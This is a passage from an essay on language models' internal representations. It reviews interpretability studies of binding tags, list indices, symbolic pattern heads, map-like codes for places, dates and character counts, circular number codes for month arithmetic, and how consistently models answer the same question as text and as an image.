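The comparison suggests that confusing captions alone produce a smaller gain than the additional vectors. But the researchers also replaced the table's rows for words such as "left of" with their own fixed numbers, one set for each word. Some of the gain in spatial relations may therefore come from these hand-supplied symbols.

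### Who sold what to whom

A language model keeps a hidden state for every token, so it doesn't have to compress a sentence into one vector. Wu and colleagues still looked for roles in a single state, the one at the end of the sentence. They compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formulas in which Eleanor is the agent, Evelyn the recipient and the cake the theme. The state for a sentence was closer to the state for its own formula than to the states for other formulas.

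Shared words could explain that result, so they swapped the names in the formulas for 2,233 sentences with two names. The swapped formula contains the same words but makes Evelyn the seller. The correct formula was still closer to the sentence, even when they shuffled the order of its clauses. The multilingual model BLOOM did little better than chance. In the other models, at least part of the information about who did what evidently reaches a single vector. But a small advantage in similarity doesn't show that Eleanor and the role of seller are separate parts of that vector, or that later layers use either.

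In a second experiment, the researchers applied the logit lens to the state just before a name and measured the probabilities of the words "agent", "recipient" and "theme". The sentences included about as many passives as actives, so word order alone couldn't reveal the role. In Llama-3, "agent" almost always had the highest probability, but after they subtracted each word's average, the correct role word ranked highest for all three roles. The same analysis of Llama-2 did not show this pattern. This is weak evidence for a stored record of who has which role, because the result concerns a role that the model is about to fill and the lens can output only words.

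### Binding identifiers

Interventions give clearer evidence that models tag the items that belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA short texts, one of which places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city one of the people lives in. They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to each name and each country:

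hidden state = content part + tag part

Suppose the first two numbers of a state are the content and the third is the tag. Alice might be (5, 0, 1) and France (3, 1, 1), while Bob is (0, 5, 2) and Thailand (1, 3, 2). To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country with the same tag.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, so that particular names and countries cancelled out. They then added the difference to the first item and subtracted it from the second. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the text:

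| Intervention | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size to both | 97% | 100% |

Exchanging one pair of tags makes the model answer as if Alice lived in Thailand, and exchanging both restores the original answers. This meets Millière and Buckner's condition, because the model uses the tags to find its answer. The answers hardly changed when the researchers gradually moved the two names' states past each other in the text, so the tags don't simply record a word's position.

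Many of the tags taken from one task also work in another. With three people instead of two, tags from the same task gave 88% accuracy and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, against a chance level of 33%. Tags from texts that list all the names before any of the countries gave 87%, but tags from a set of biographies gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, and the tags worked more reliably in larger models. They also found a question-answering task in which the model binds items differently.

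Each tagged state has separable parts, and its content part stays the same whatever the tag. But a tag only links two items. It doesn't mark Alice as the resident and France as the place. Tags are also less like discrete symbols than the name "ID" suggests. Mixtures of two tags often work as tags, and the model confuses tags that lie close together.

Additive tags also need a separate state for each item. The states for France and Thailand add up to (4, 4, 3), whether or not their tags are exchanged first. Combining these states into one vector by adding them would therefore bring back the original binding problem, which a tensor product would avoid.

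### How models find the right item

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models find an item again in longer lists. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. One of their examples uses two texts:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Alternative:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

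They copied the state at the last position from the alternative run into the original run, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer reveals what the copied state contained:

| What the copied state picks out | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The second pair in the list | jam |
| The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| The word "pie" itself | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

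All three signals affected the answers. An index such as "second" is the most symbol-like, because it's the same whatever name and object the second pair contains. But with 20 groups of items, this index determined Gemma 2 2B's answers only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The signals for a particular name or object mattered more there. A combination of all three signals predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

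This makes the comparison with classical symbols less exact. A pointer in a computer program finds the tenth item as reliably as the first, whatever the item is. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the models use an index that becomes less precise in the middle of a list, along with signals that depend on the fillers. People also remember the beginning and end of a list best, so this kind of error doesn't by itself rule out a language of thought. But the findings do show that the models' ability to retrieve an item depends partly on its position and content.

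### Variables in pattern tasks

A stricter test uses words whose meanings are irrelevant. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern, ABA or ABB, and the beginning of a third. After "cup tree cup" and "lamp fish lamp", for instance, "road shoe" should continue with "road". The model was right 95% of the time with random words. Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

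1. Heads in the early layers compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
2. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. Heads in the late layers find the word that has this mark in the unfinished example.

To separate a word from its mark, the researchers used pairs of examples such as "cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup". Both end in "cup", but it's an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying the relevant heads' outputs from one example into the other shifted the model towards the pattern of the example they came from. As the researchers switched off the heads with the strongest effects, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost none of those heads were left.

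The marks are a good candidate for role-filler independence, since each can apply to any word. But the heads' outputs retained some information about the particular words, so Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism as only approximately symbolic. The heads in the second group are largely the same ones that produce summaries of a task (the two measures have a correlation of 0.82). Luo and colleagues' task vectors are similar summaries, and they transferred from text to pictures, so the same symbol-like step might also work on pictures, but Yang and colleagues tested only text.

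In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on similar patterns. Their analysis suggests that a single state can have separate compartments. In the early layers, the state at the last position seems to hold the A word and the B word of the unfinished example in different sets of directions. Later layers rotate these directions, depending on the pattern, so that the right word ends up in the directions used for the output. The evidence for the rotation comes from probes and from plots of how the states change through the layers, not from interventions on the compartments.

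They did intervene on the pattern itself, by swapping the average state for an ABA example with that for an ABB example. In a transformer trained on 100 different words and only two patterns, this switched 5% of the answers to the other pattern. With ten patterns, it switched 95%. Networks also needed variety in the roles each word took. When each word appeared only as an A or only as a B during training, the networks could solve familiar cases without any general mechanism, and the intervention almost never worked.

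The intervention worked every time even in a network without attention, which received all the words joined end to end in one vector. So a network doesn't need attention to develop this signature. Li and Webb call the signature symbolic, but with only two patterns, a network could pass the same test without any symbols for A and B. It would only need to store a switch between "repeat the first word" and "repeat the second word".

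### Binding objects in pictures

Vision-language models use a similar index for pictures. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) showed Qwen2-VL-7B coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them. At the end of the caption, the middle layers represented the undescribed shape's location, and later layers represented its colour and form. The model apparently identifies the location first and then retrieves the features of the shape there.

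To test this, they asked the model for the colour of one of four shapes in a grid. For each image patch, an attention head computes a "key", a vector that helps determine how much the head draws on that patch. The researchers estimated the average difference between the keys at two locations and used it to swap two shapes' locations in the keys, without changing the picture. When they did this at the layers that retrieve colours, the model named the other shape's colour in 93–99% of cases. This closely resembles Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of tags, with location in the picture as the tag.

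The mechanism also explains some of the model's errors. When the shapes in a 4 × 4 grid shared few features, the model identified the missing one in 79% of cases. When the shapes shared many features, the model's code for location was weaker and its accuracy fell to 59%. Replacing the weak code with an average from the easier pictures raised accuracy to 70%.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found similar indices in five models and traced their origin. They ran a model on a picture of a row of coloured squares, then copied its state at the last token into a run on a different row. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying the state from layers 20 to 22 made the model name the colour of the new picture's square in the same place as the old answer, while copying the state from later layers made it name the old picture's colour.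 The index therefore works whatever colour is in that place.

Most of this spatial information came from the image encoder rather than the language model. Cui and colleagues trained probes to read an object's position from its own patches, and the probes also worked on nearby patches of empty background. Strengthening this signal across whole photographs corrected up to 55% of the models' earlier mistakes. The language model also added an index at the objects' patches, as it does at words, but this had a smaller effect. The language model creates the indices itself for text, but for pictures it mostly uses the encoder's layout, which is more like a set of coordinates than a set of names.

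Assouel and colleagues found some evidence that the one model they tested can use the same index for an object in both image patches and words. The caption's words first carried the features of the shape they described and then, in the middle layers, its location in the picture. Changing the location information that the patches passed on in those layers affected the model's answers.

### Structure across positions

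Much of the structure in these experiments is spread across positions. For example, the tags for Alice and France are in two different hidden states, and attention brings them together. Single states also have some structure, such as the index at the last position or the compartments in Li and Webb's networks, but they seem to contain mainly what the model needs to predict its next word.

A written sentence also keeps its words in different places, and it still has constituents. If the representation is the whole series of hidden states, the states for France and Thailand are literal parts of it, as Fodor required, and attention is an operation that responds to how they are tagged. In this respect a transformer is closer to a classical language of thought than Smolensky's grids are, because its parts don't need to be recovered from a blend.

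The transformer's input already arrives as a series of words, so one can fairly object to counting the separate positions as evidence of structure in the model. That objection doesn't apply to the tags, which aren't in the input. The model computes them, and they keep working when a researcher moves them to a different task. Millière and Buckner still regard it as an open question whether such mechanisms amount to a classical architecture, and the vague indices and partial dependence on content are good reasons for caution.

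It is harder to show that this structure belongs to the shared code. Most studies that support a hub compare one vector per sentence, picture or concept, so they can't detect tags that link several states. An English sentence and its Chinese translation may also differ in word order and number of tokens, and a picture has hundreds of patches, so their states don't match up one by one. The structure is shared only if the tags and the operations that use them are the same for all these inputs.

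Feng and Steinhardt tested transfer only between tasks in English. A more direct test would estimate the difference between two tags from English texts and use it to swap the countries in a Chinese text about Alice and Bob, or the colours of two objects in a picture. If the answers changed as they do in English, the inputs would share a way of combining concepts as well as the concepts. If the swap worked only after a fitted conversion, each language or type of input would have its own way of binding, and these would only be aligned.

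## Evidence of analog and map-like codes

Binding tags and list indices sometimes behave more like positions on a scale than like words. A hub might therefore hold much of its content in an iconic or analog format, as a map or thermometer does.

To show that a network uses an analog or map-like code, researchers have to find that relations among things in the world, such as which city is further north, reappear as relations among the network's vectors, and that the network computes with those relations. The second is harder to show, because a network may not use everything that a probe can decode.

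### Maps of colour, places and dates

The earliest studies looked only for the first finding. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compared the vectors for English colour terms with CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people. Models trained only on text partly reproduced the CIELAB arrangement, and larger models matched it more closely. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) tested whether the vectors for cities and countries have the layout of real geography. They found only limited geographic information, though larger models had more of it.

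Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found much clearer maps in the Llama-2 models. They trained linear probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the hidden state at the end of its name. In the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in location among places worldwide and 86% among places in the United States, but only 36% within New York City.

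Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe can create a map the network doesn't have. Suppose a network labels each city only by its country, with (1, 0, 0) for France, (0, 1, 0) for Japan and (0, 0, 1) for Peru. The three vectors are equally far apart, so they don't encode where the countries are. But a probe can learn from the researcher's latitude data to multiply the entries by 46, 36 and −9 and add the results, which gives roughly the right latitude for every city.

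To check whether the hidden states held only separate country labels, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. With only such labels, a probe would have no basis for placing the missing country. The error for each place was the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself, so random guessing would score 0.5. In the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a country was left out. The probe tended to get the missing country's direction right but not its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, because the model might also have labels for larger regions. Within New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to guessing.

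Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether such maps affect a model's output. In two small models, they edited the hidden states of city names so that a probe would place each city nearer to its true location or further from it. Edits toward the true location improved predictions of the city's country, and edits away from it made them worse. But country labels could also explain this result, because strengthening a label for France would both improve the probe's estimate and help the model predict "France".

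A later experiment on time is harder to explain with labels. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) used the names of songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 to fit a curve through the hidden states of Llama 2 7B, with one point on the curve for each date. He then asked the model for the release dates of 1,400 works, while adding the point for a different year to the hidden state at the end of each title. The model's answers moved towards the chosen year, mostly when he intervened in the first half of the layers. He used the curve to steer answers towards 70 different years, but it occupied only three dimensions, so the years can't all have had directions at right angles to one another. However, the method only partly worked, its success depended on the target year, and he had to multiply the added vector by 100.

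Directions in a scene also have a map-like layout. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025, *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*) found that a small Llama 3.2 model has roughly opposite vectors for "left" and "right", and for "above" and "below". The vector for "diagonally above and right" was close to the sum of "above" and "right", but only within a three-dimensional subspace chosen because the relations varied most there. The sums were off by an average of 6° in that subspace and 67° in the full space. Steering along these directions gave evidence that the model uses the subspace for its predictions. The result fits either a language-like or a map-like format, because "above and right" is both a sum of two word-like parts and a direction on a map.

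Researchers have compared the layout across languages most directly for colour. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) used colour descriptions that people had written in ten languages and measured agreement with CKA, the score based on all pairwise similarities. The layouts for different languages agreed fairly well at the input, with scores of 0.56 to 0.71, and less well at the output, with 0.29 to 0.56. Agreement with CIELAB's perceptual layout was much weaker. In samples of 122 English descriptions, it peaked at 0.20 to 0.26, usually in the first layers, and fell to 0.08 to 0.17 by the last. Descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", matched the perceptual layout three to four times as well as those without one, such as "dull teal".

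Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models share a geometry of colour language more than one of colour perception. If so, the layout is still map-like, but it maps how people use colour words. Agreement between languages did not peak in the middle layers, where hubs usually lie, and in one model it fell to 0.13 there. This need not contradict the hub results, since the descriptions came from a colour-naming study and not from translation. Loyola and colleagues also found that probes classified colours best in the layers that best matched CIELAB, but only 12.5% of the correlations they computed were significant. They ran no interventions, so it is unknown whether the models use the layout.

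### A curve that counts characters

The clearest case of a network computing with an analog code comes from Anthropic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published in October 2025, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. Claude receives the text as tokens rather than as a visible page, so it has to calculate how many characters are in the current line, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

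Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Neighbouring counts lay close together, and probes trained to read the count were typically off by about five characters. Ten features covered the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 for one and about 45 to 65 for the next. The ranges widened as the counts grew, as they do in animals' sense of number.

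The model represents the width of the line on a second curve, and an attention head compares the two by rotating one against the other. A simplified version with a circle shows how this works. Put each count i at an angle of 2i degrees and each width k at 2k degrees. If the head turns the width back by 10°, the product of the two vectors is

cos(2(k − 5 − i)°)

The head's attention score is greatest when five characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model represented each quantity as a single number, the head could only multiply the character count by the line width, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

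In Claude, the vectors for a count and the same width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the rotation. After it, the head matches each count with a slightly larger width, and the matched vectors have a similarity of nearly 1. So the network encodes the same kind of quantity in two coordinate systems and aligns them itself. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Later, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

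Interventions confirm that Claude uses the curve. In one test sentence, the line had reached 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. Replacing the average vector for 42 with the one for another count, within the six dimensions, changed whether the model predicted a new line. Inserting the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes, made some of the counting heads attend to these characters as well as to the last line break, and the model no longer predicted the new line correctly. Most of the 180 other character pairs tested had only moderate effects.

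This meets both conditions for an analog code. But the quantity is a property of text layout that Claude computes in its early layers, so the study doesn't show that the shared middle region represents meanings in the same format.

### Six months after August

Months are closer to the kind of content that a hub carries. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, with December next to January. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then turning 14 into February. It does not move halfway round the circle, although that would be a natural method.

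The model holds each number as a set of positions on circles. On a circle of period T, the number n sits at

(cos(360° · n/T), sin(360° · n/T))

so numbers that leave the same remainder after division by T have the same position. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of 17, which is at position 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on that of period 5, at 7 on that of period 10 and at 17 on that of period 100. For the August question, four of the circles give:

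| Circle | August (8) | Six | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Period 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Period 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Period 100 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Addition happens separately on each circle. On the circle of period 10, one step is 36°, so 8 is at 288° and 6 is at 216°. These angles add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the position of 4. Only 14 fits all four results in the last column.

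The calculation takes place at the last position of the prompt:

1. By layer 18, attention has brought the month and the number of months to this position.
2. In the feed-forward part of layer 18, a group of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, computes the sum on the different circles.
3. Later layers convert 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues did not trace how.

The circle of months is present at the word "August" throughout the layers, but at the last position a probe couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The model therefore has a map of the year but doesn't use it for this sum. A study that found only the circle at "August" would have wrongly concluded that the model uses it to add.

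The model uses the same neurons for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours of the day. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Such transfers worked in at least 40% of cases for all three kinds of question, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention. Copying from a month question into a sum produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, though both correspond to September.

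Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%.

For the steering test, the researchers fitted probes for the circles on ordinary sums alone and used them to set the sum in other questions. Asked for the month four months after March, the model should reach 7 and answer "July". Moving its positions on the circles to those for 6 should make it answer "June". The answers generally followed the chosen number for months, weekdays and hours. This goes further than steering sums through English number words, because it changes the number without using a word. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, which they take as a sign that the circles alone may not override the rest of the computation. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but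 incomplete". A vector that large could also act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The transfers between sums and months are better evidence, since they use states the model produced itself.

If information is available to many kinds of inference, one would expect a shared adding mechanism, but the availability has limits. Llama can convert 14 to February, yet it failed when Feucht and colleagues asked it directly for remainders after division by 12. It often got prompts such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but it had still computed the right sum in 63% of the interventions. Converting sums to months seems to be a separate skill that doesn't give the model a general rule. The researchers studied one model, in English, and only questions that count forwards.

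### Whether the circles are closer to digits than to pictures

One could object that these circles are not analog. The residue number system does arithmetic on numbers written as lists of remainders, and a remainder is much like a digit. For example, the position of 17 on the period-10 circle gives its last digit, 7. Whole numbers occupy only two points on the smallest circle, 180° apart, and five on the next, 72° apart, so later layers could easily treat each point as a separate symbol.

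The similarities between numbers support this reply. If the four circles in the table had equal size, the cosine similarity between the codes for 17 and 18 would be 0.28, and between 17 and 27 it would be 0.95. A map of the number line should put 17 closer to 18 than to 27, but this code puts it closer to 27, which has the same last digit, as a comparison of the written numerals would.

The neurons also seem to work in a partly digital way. Some have one set of weights that responds when the hour is a multiple of five and another that responds when the number to be added leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five, and they multiply the two responses. This is closer to looking up an entry in a small addition table than to turning a dial. For months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons split the two inputs between two sets of weights in this way.

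The code is nearly digital on the small circles but analog on the large ones. On the circle of period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, too close for an imprecise network to separate reliably. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons for odd and even sums, the model's predictions spread to neighbouring answers, as one would expect if the model kept a rough position on a scale but lost the digit that makes it precise. The code resembles a clock, whose hour hand gives the approximate time and whose minute hand gives a precise reading that repeats every hour.

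Even a fully digital code for numbers would not be a sentence. A position on a set of circles has no subject or predicate, and the state that represents 14 doesn't record whether the model added six to August or eight to June. After layer 18, interventions on the month at the last position became about 80 percentage points less successful, which suggests that the model had already used the month in the addition. The original words remain at their own positions in the prompt, but the sum has no separate parts for the month and the number of months.

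### Picture puzzles and reasoning in words

Psychologists have long argued about whether people imagine scenes with picture-like representations or with descriptions. Language models now provide a new case. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, adapted a task from 1989 in which someone imagines a capital D, turns it 90° to the left, attaches a J below it and says what the result looks like. The answer is an umbrella. They used 12 of the original puzzles and wrote 48 new ones, so that most could not have been in the training data. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 by how well it described the final figure:

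| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| 100 human participants | 2.85 |
| o3 when it also generated images | 2.77 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |

McCarty and Morales argue that the best models solved the puzzles by propositional reasoning, which operates on descriptions rather than pictures. They point out that GPT-5 did better with more written reasoning, while o3 did worse when it generated images.

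Neither finding shows what format the hidden states have. The image generator was a separate tool that often combines shapes badly, so its pictures could mislead a model with any internal format. The effect of longer reasoning shows that written steps are useful, but those steps are text outside the embedding space, and a model might use map-like states to produce each one. People don't need mental pictures to succeed at the task either. Of the 100 participants, the only one who reported having no mental imagery had the fifth-highest score.

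McCarty and Morales also consider an explanation between pictures and descriptions. Some psychologists separate object imagery, which concerns colour and surface detail, from spatial imagery, which concerns position and movement. A model could have spatial imagery without object imagery, and the directions that Tehenan and colleagues found would be a modest start towards spatial imagery. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) uses the same distinction but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that language models are good at propositional reasoning and multimodal models increasingly handle object imagery, but both lack a built-in way to perform spatial transformations such as rotating an object in three dimensions.

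The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because a description is often enough for a quarter turn of a letter. Someone who knows that a D has a straight side and a curved side can work out in words that the curved side ends up on top. A 50° rotation of an irregular solid is much harder to describe. Scores alone can't show which method a model uses, for the reason Anderson gave in 1978. Researchers would have to look inside the model, for example for a state that passes through intermediate angles as the model computes the turn.

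### An amodal code that is not a language

The human sense of approximate number, which works on both dots and tones, shows that a code can be independent of any one sensory modality without being sentence-like. Haimovici describes two characteristic effects. Two numbers are easier to tell apart when the difference between them is larger and, for a given difference, when the numbers are smaller. A simple code with both effects places each number n at log₂ n on a line, with the same amount of blur at every position. On this line, 5 and 7 are 0.49 apart, while 30 and 32 are only 0.09 apart.

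Experiments have also found transfer from one sense to another, so the code counts as amodal by the criterion of inputs. Other findings support calling it perceptual. Monkeys have neurons tuned to particular numbers, much as neurons in the visual system respond to edges, and one proposal is that the whole system is a sense in its own right. Even so, it would be a sense of number, separate from sight and hearing.

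Martínez Manrique (2024), in *The Amodality of Language*, proposes a stricter requirement, that an amodal concept must function without help from perceptual representations. If the mind stored an amodal concept of a horse but had to call up a visual image to use it, the amodal part would be little more than a label. He discusses the psychologist Susan Carey's view that infants have innate, iconic representations of objects, agents and approximate number. He argues that such representations can be amodal, but doubts that they are iconic. The first point is enough for the comparison with hubs, because an analog code can meet his requirement if the system can compare and add quantities without converting them back into sights or sounds.

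A hub could work in the same way. It might give similar vectors to a Chinese sentence about seven cups, a photograph of seven cups and a recording of seven tones, and the network's later layers might compare or add the quantities directly, using the same code for all three inputs. Yet the code could not represent "not seven", and a position halfway between 7 and 9 would mean "about eight" rather than "seven or nine". Feucht and colleagues' circles could be part of such a hub, but the researchers tested them only on text. One could test whether the circles are amodal by replacing the model's state for the 8 in "6+8=" with its state for a picture of eight cups and checking whether it still answers 14.

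### Two formats in one vector

A network can use several formats at once, because a hidden state is a sum of many contributions. Some directions in that state can encode a position on a scale while others encode something more like a symbol. The same directions can do both if the scale is curved. Suppose the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a straight line. No single threshold separates the 1960s from both neighbours. If the line bends so that the decades lie at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), a component that reads the second coordinate can pick out the 1960s, and one that reads the first can still order the decades.

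Modell found this arrangement in Llama 2. The vectors that encode a work's release date also separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, although a linear probe explained only 34–44% of the variation in each decade feature. The vectors for American places also separate many of the states. His steering experiment tested whether the model uses the dates but not whether it uses the decades, so it is unclear whether the model treats decades as categories.

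Gurnee and colleagues likewise describe Claude's character counts either as ten discrete features or as one continuous curve, and regard these as two views of the same object. If format depends on both structure and the operations that exploit it, then how the model uses the counts bears on which view is right. The attention heads that rotate one count against another use the curve as a scale, while the final decision about whether to break the line uses a threshold to produce a yes-or-no result.

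Binding tags could add sentence-like structure to an analog code. In Feng and Steinhardt's text about Alice and Bob, the state for France might hold its position on a world map and, in other directions, the tag that links France to Alice. The network could use the tag to answer where Alice lives and the map to answer whether she lives further north than Bob. Researchers have found both tags and maps in Llama models, but in separate experiments.

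Such a state would resemble saying "the fish was this long" while holding out both hands. The sentence has a subject and a predicate, and one of its parts is analog. Defenders of the language of thought could accept this, because their theory requires parts that keep their identity when they combine, and an analog part can do this. An analog code in a hub therefore doesn't rule out a language of thought. But the sentence-like structure would have to come from the tags and roles, and a network could share its maps across languages and pictures while binding their contents differently for each.

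## Evidence from behaviour in different languages and formats

Suppose a model does all its thinking in one amodal code, with the same concepts and ways of combining them across languages and pictures. Once it has encoded a question, the original language or format should no longer matter. Its answers should therefore show the same knowledge and inferences whether the question arrives in Chinese, in English or as a picture, apart from errors in encoding the input.

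Researchers test this prediction by posing the same problem as text and as an image, or by asking in one language for a fact that appeared in the model's training data only in another. Many of these tests need only the model's answers, so they can include commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't record.

### Chess boards, molecules and sheet music

A fair comparison needs a text and a picture that carry the same information. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, used four fields that have a standard notation of each kind. A chess position can be a drawing of the board or a line of letters and digits, and a molecule can be a diagram or a string of symbols. The other two fields were music and graphs, which are networks of points and links. The researchers wrote 3,200 questions with four options each and tested 21 models. The table gives accuracy for four of them, and how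 often the text and the picture led to the same answer:

| | Text | Picture | Both together | Same answer to text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 63.2% | 85.7% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7% | 65.3% | 83.0% | 63.0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 82.7% | 57.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 54.7% | 47.5% | 51.9% | 44.7% |

Some agreement is inevitable, because two good solvers will often both be right. If two unrelated solvers have accuracies p and q, and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options, they agree with probability

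pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/3

Given GPT-5's two accuracies, the agreement expected by chance is 0.53 and the maximum possible is 0.83, so the observed 0.63 is only about a third of the way from chance to the maximum. Even this may overstate the model's consistency, since unrelated solvers also agree more than the chance formula predicts if some questions are easy for everyone.

However, the low agreement might come from misreading the input rather than from separate ways of thinking in each format. GPT-5 answered 81% of the music questions correctly from text but 34% from sheet music, whereas in chess it did slightly better with the picture. Tang and colleagues found that models reported nonexistent links in a graph when the image encoder had cut the picture near a point where lines crossed. Text also caused problems, because tokenizers split the strings for molecules into meaningless pieces.

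GPT-5's results on graphs fit this explanation. It answered 79% of the questions correctly from the table of links and 68% from the drawing, but 99.9% when it had both. The model could evidently do the reasoning required, but with only one format it probably lost some of the information when reading the input.

### Questions rendered as images

Researchers can check more easily whether a model has read an image if the image contains only text. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) rendered exam and mathematics questions as images and had each model transcribe them first. Its main scores include only questions that the model transcribed with every letter and digit correct. It then posed each question as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer all three times for 90.7% of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 90.3% and the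 small model Phi-4 for 14.9%. Most models did best with text, as in *Same Task, Different Circuits*.

The researchers also wrote new systems of equations, which no model could have memorised. GPT-5-mini solved 98.7% of these as text, 97.3% as images and 95.3% in mixed form, and its answers matched across formats for 91.9%. This is close to the 91.5% obtained by multiplying the three accuracies, so the model's few errors seem to fall on different questions in each format. Separate processes for text and images would produce this pattern, but so would a single process that makes occasional random slips. To distinguish them, one would need to know how often the answer changes between two equivalent texts.

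A harder version of the test shows how much answers can vary within one format. It compared the text of each question with ten images of it in different fonts, colours and resolutions, and GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to every version for only 67.6% of questions. Most models did better with coloured text than with black. Since a difference between red and black text wouldn't show that a model thinks about them in separate codes, a difference between text and images doesn't establish separate codes either.

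For the open models, van Sprang and colleagues found that consistency rose with the similarity between hidden states for images and those for matching words. They suggest that answers diverge because text and images occupy distinct regions of the space. But better models may have both more similar states and more consistent answers, and the researchers leave the question of causation to future work.

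The most recent model in these comparisons of text and images has almost no gap on several tests. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, compared seven models, including GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025:

| | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, image | Qwen3-VL 8B, text | Qwen3-VL 8B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 92.3% | 90.9% | 78.4% | 71.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 81.3% | 80.1% | 43.8% | 35.0% |
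| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.8% | 96.5% | 93.6% | 30.7% |

Results on real documents were less consistent. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 97.5% of questions about Wikipedia passages when given text and 71.7% when given screenshots. On scientific articles, it did much better with page images than with text.

Qwen3-VL's accuracy in mathematics fell sharply when problems were presented as images, mainly because it skipped the working rather than because it misread the problems. Its answers averaged 32 characters for images, compared with 618 for text. When it transcribed the image first and then solved the transcript in a separate run, its accuracy returned to 94.8%.

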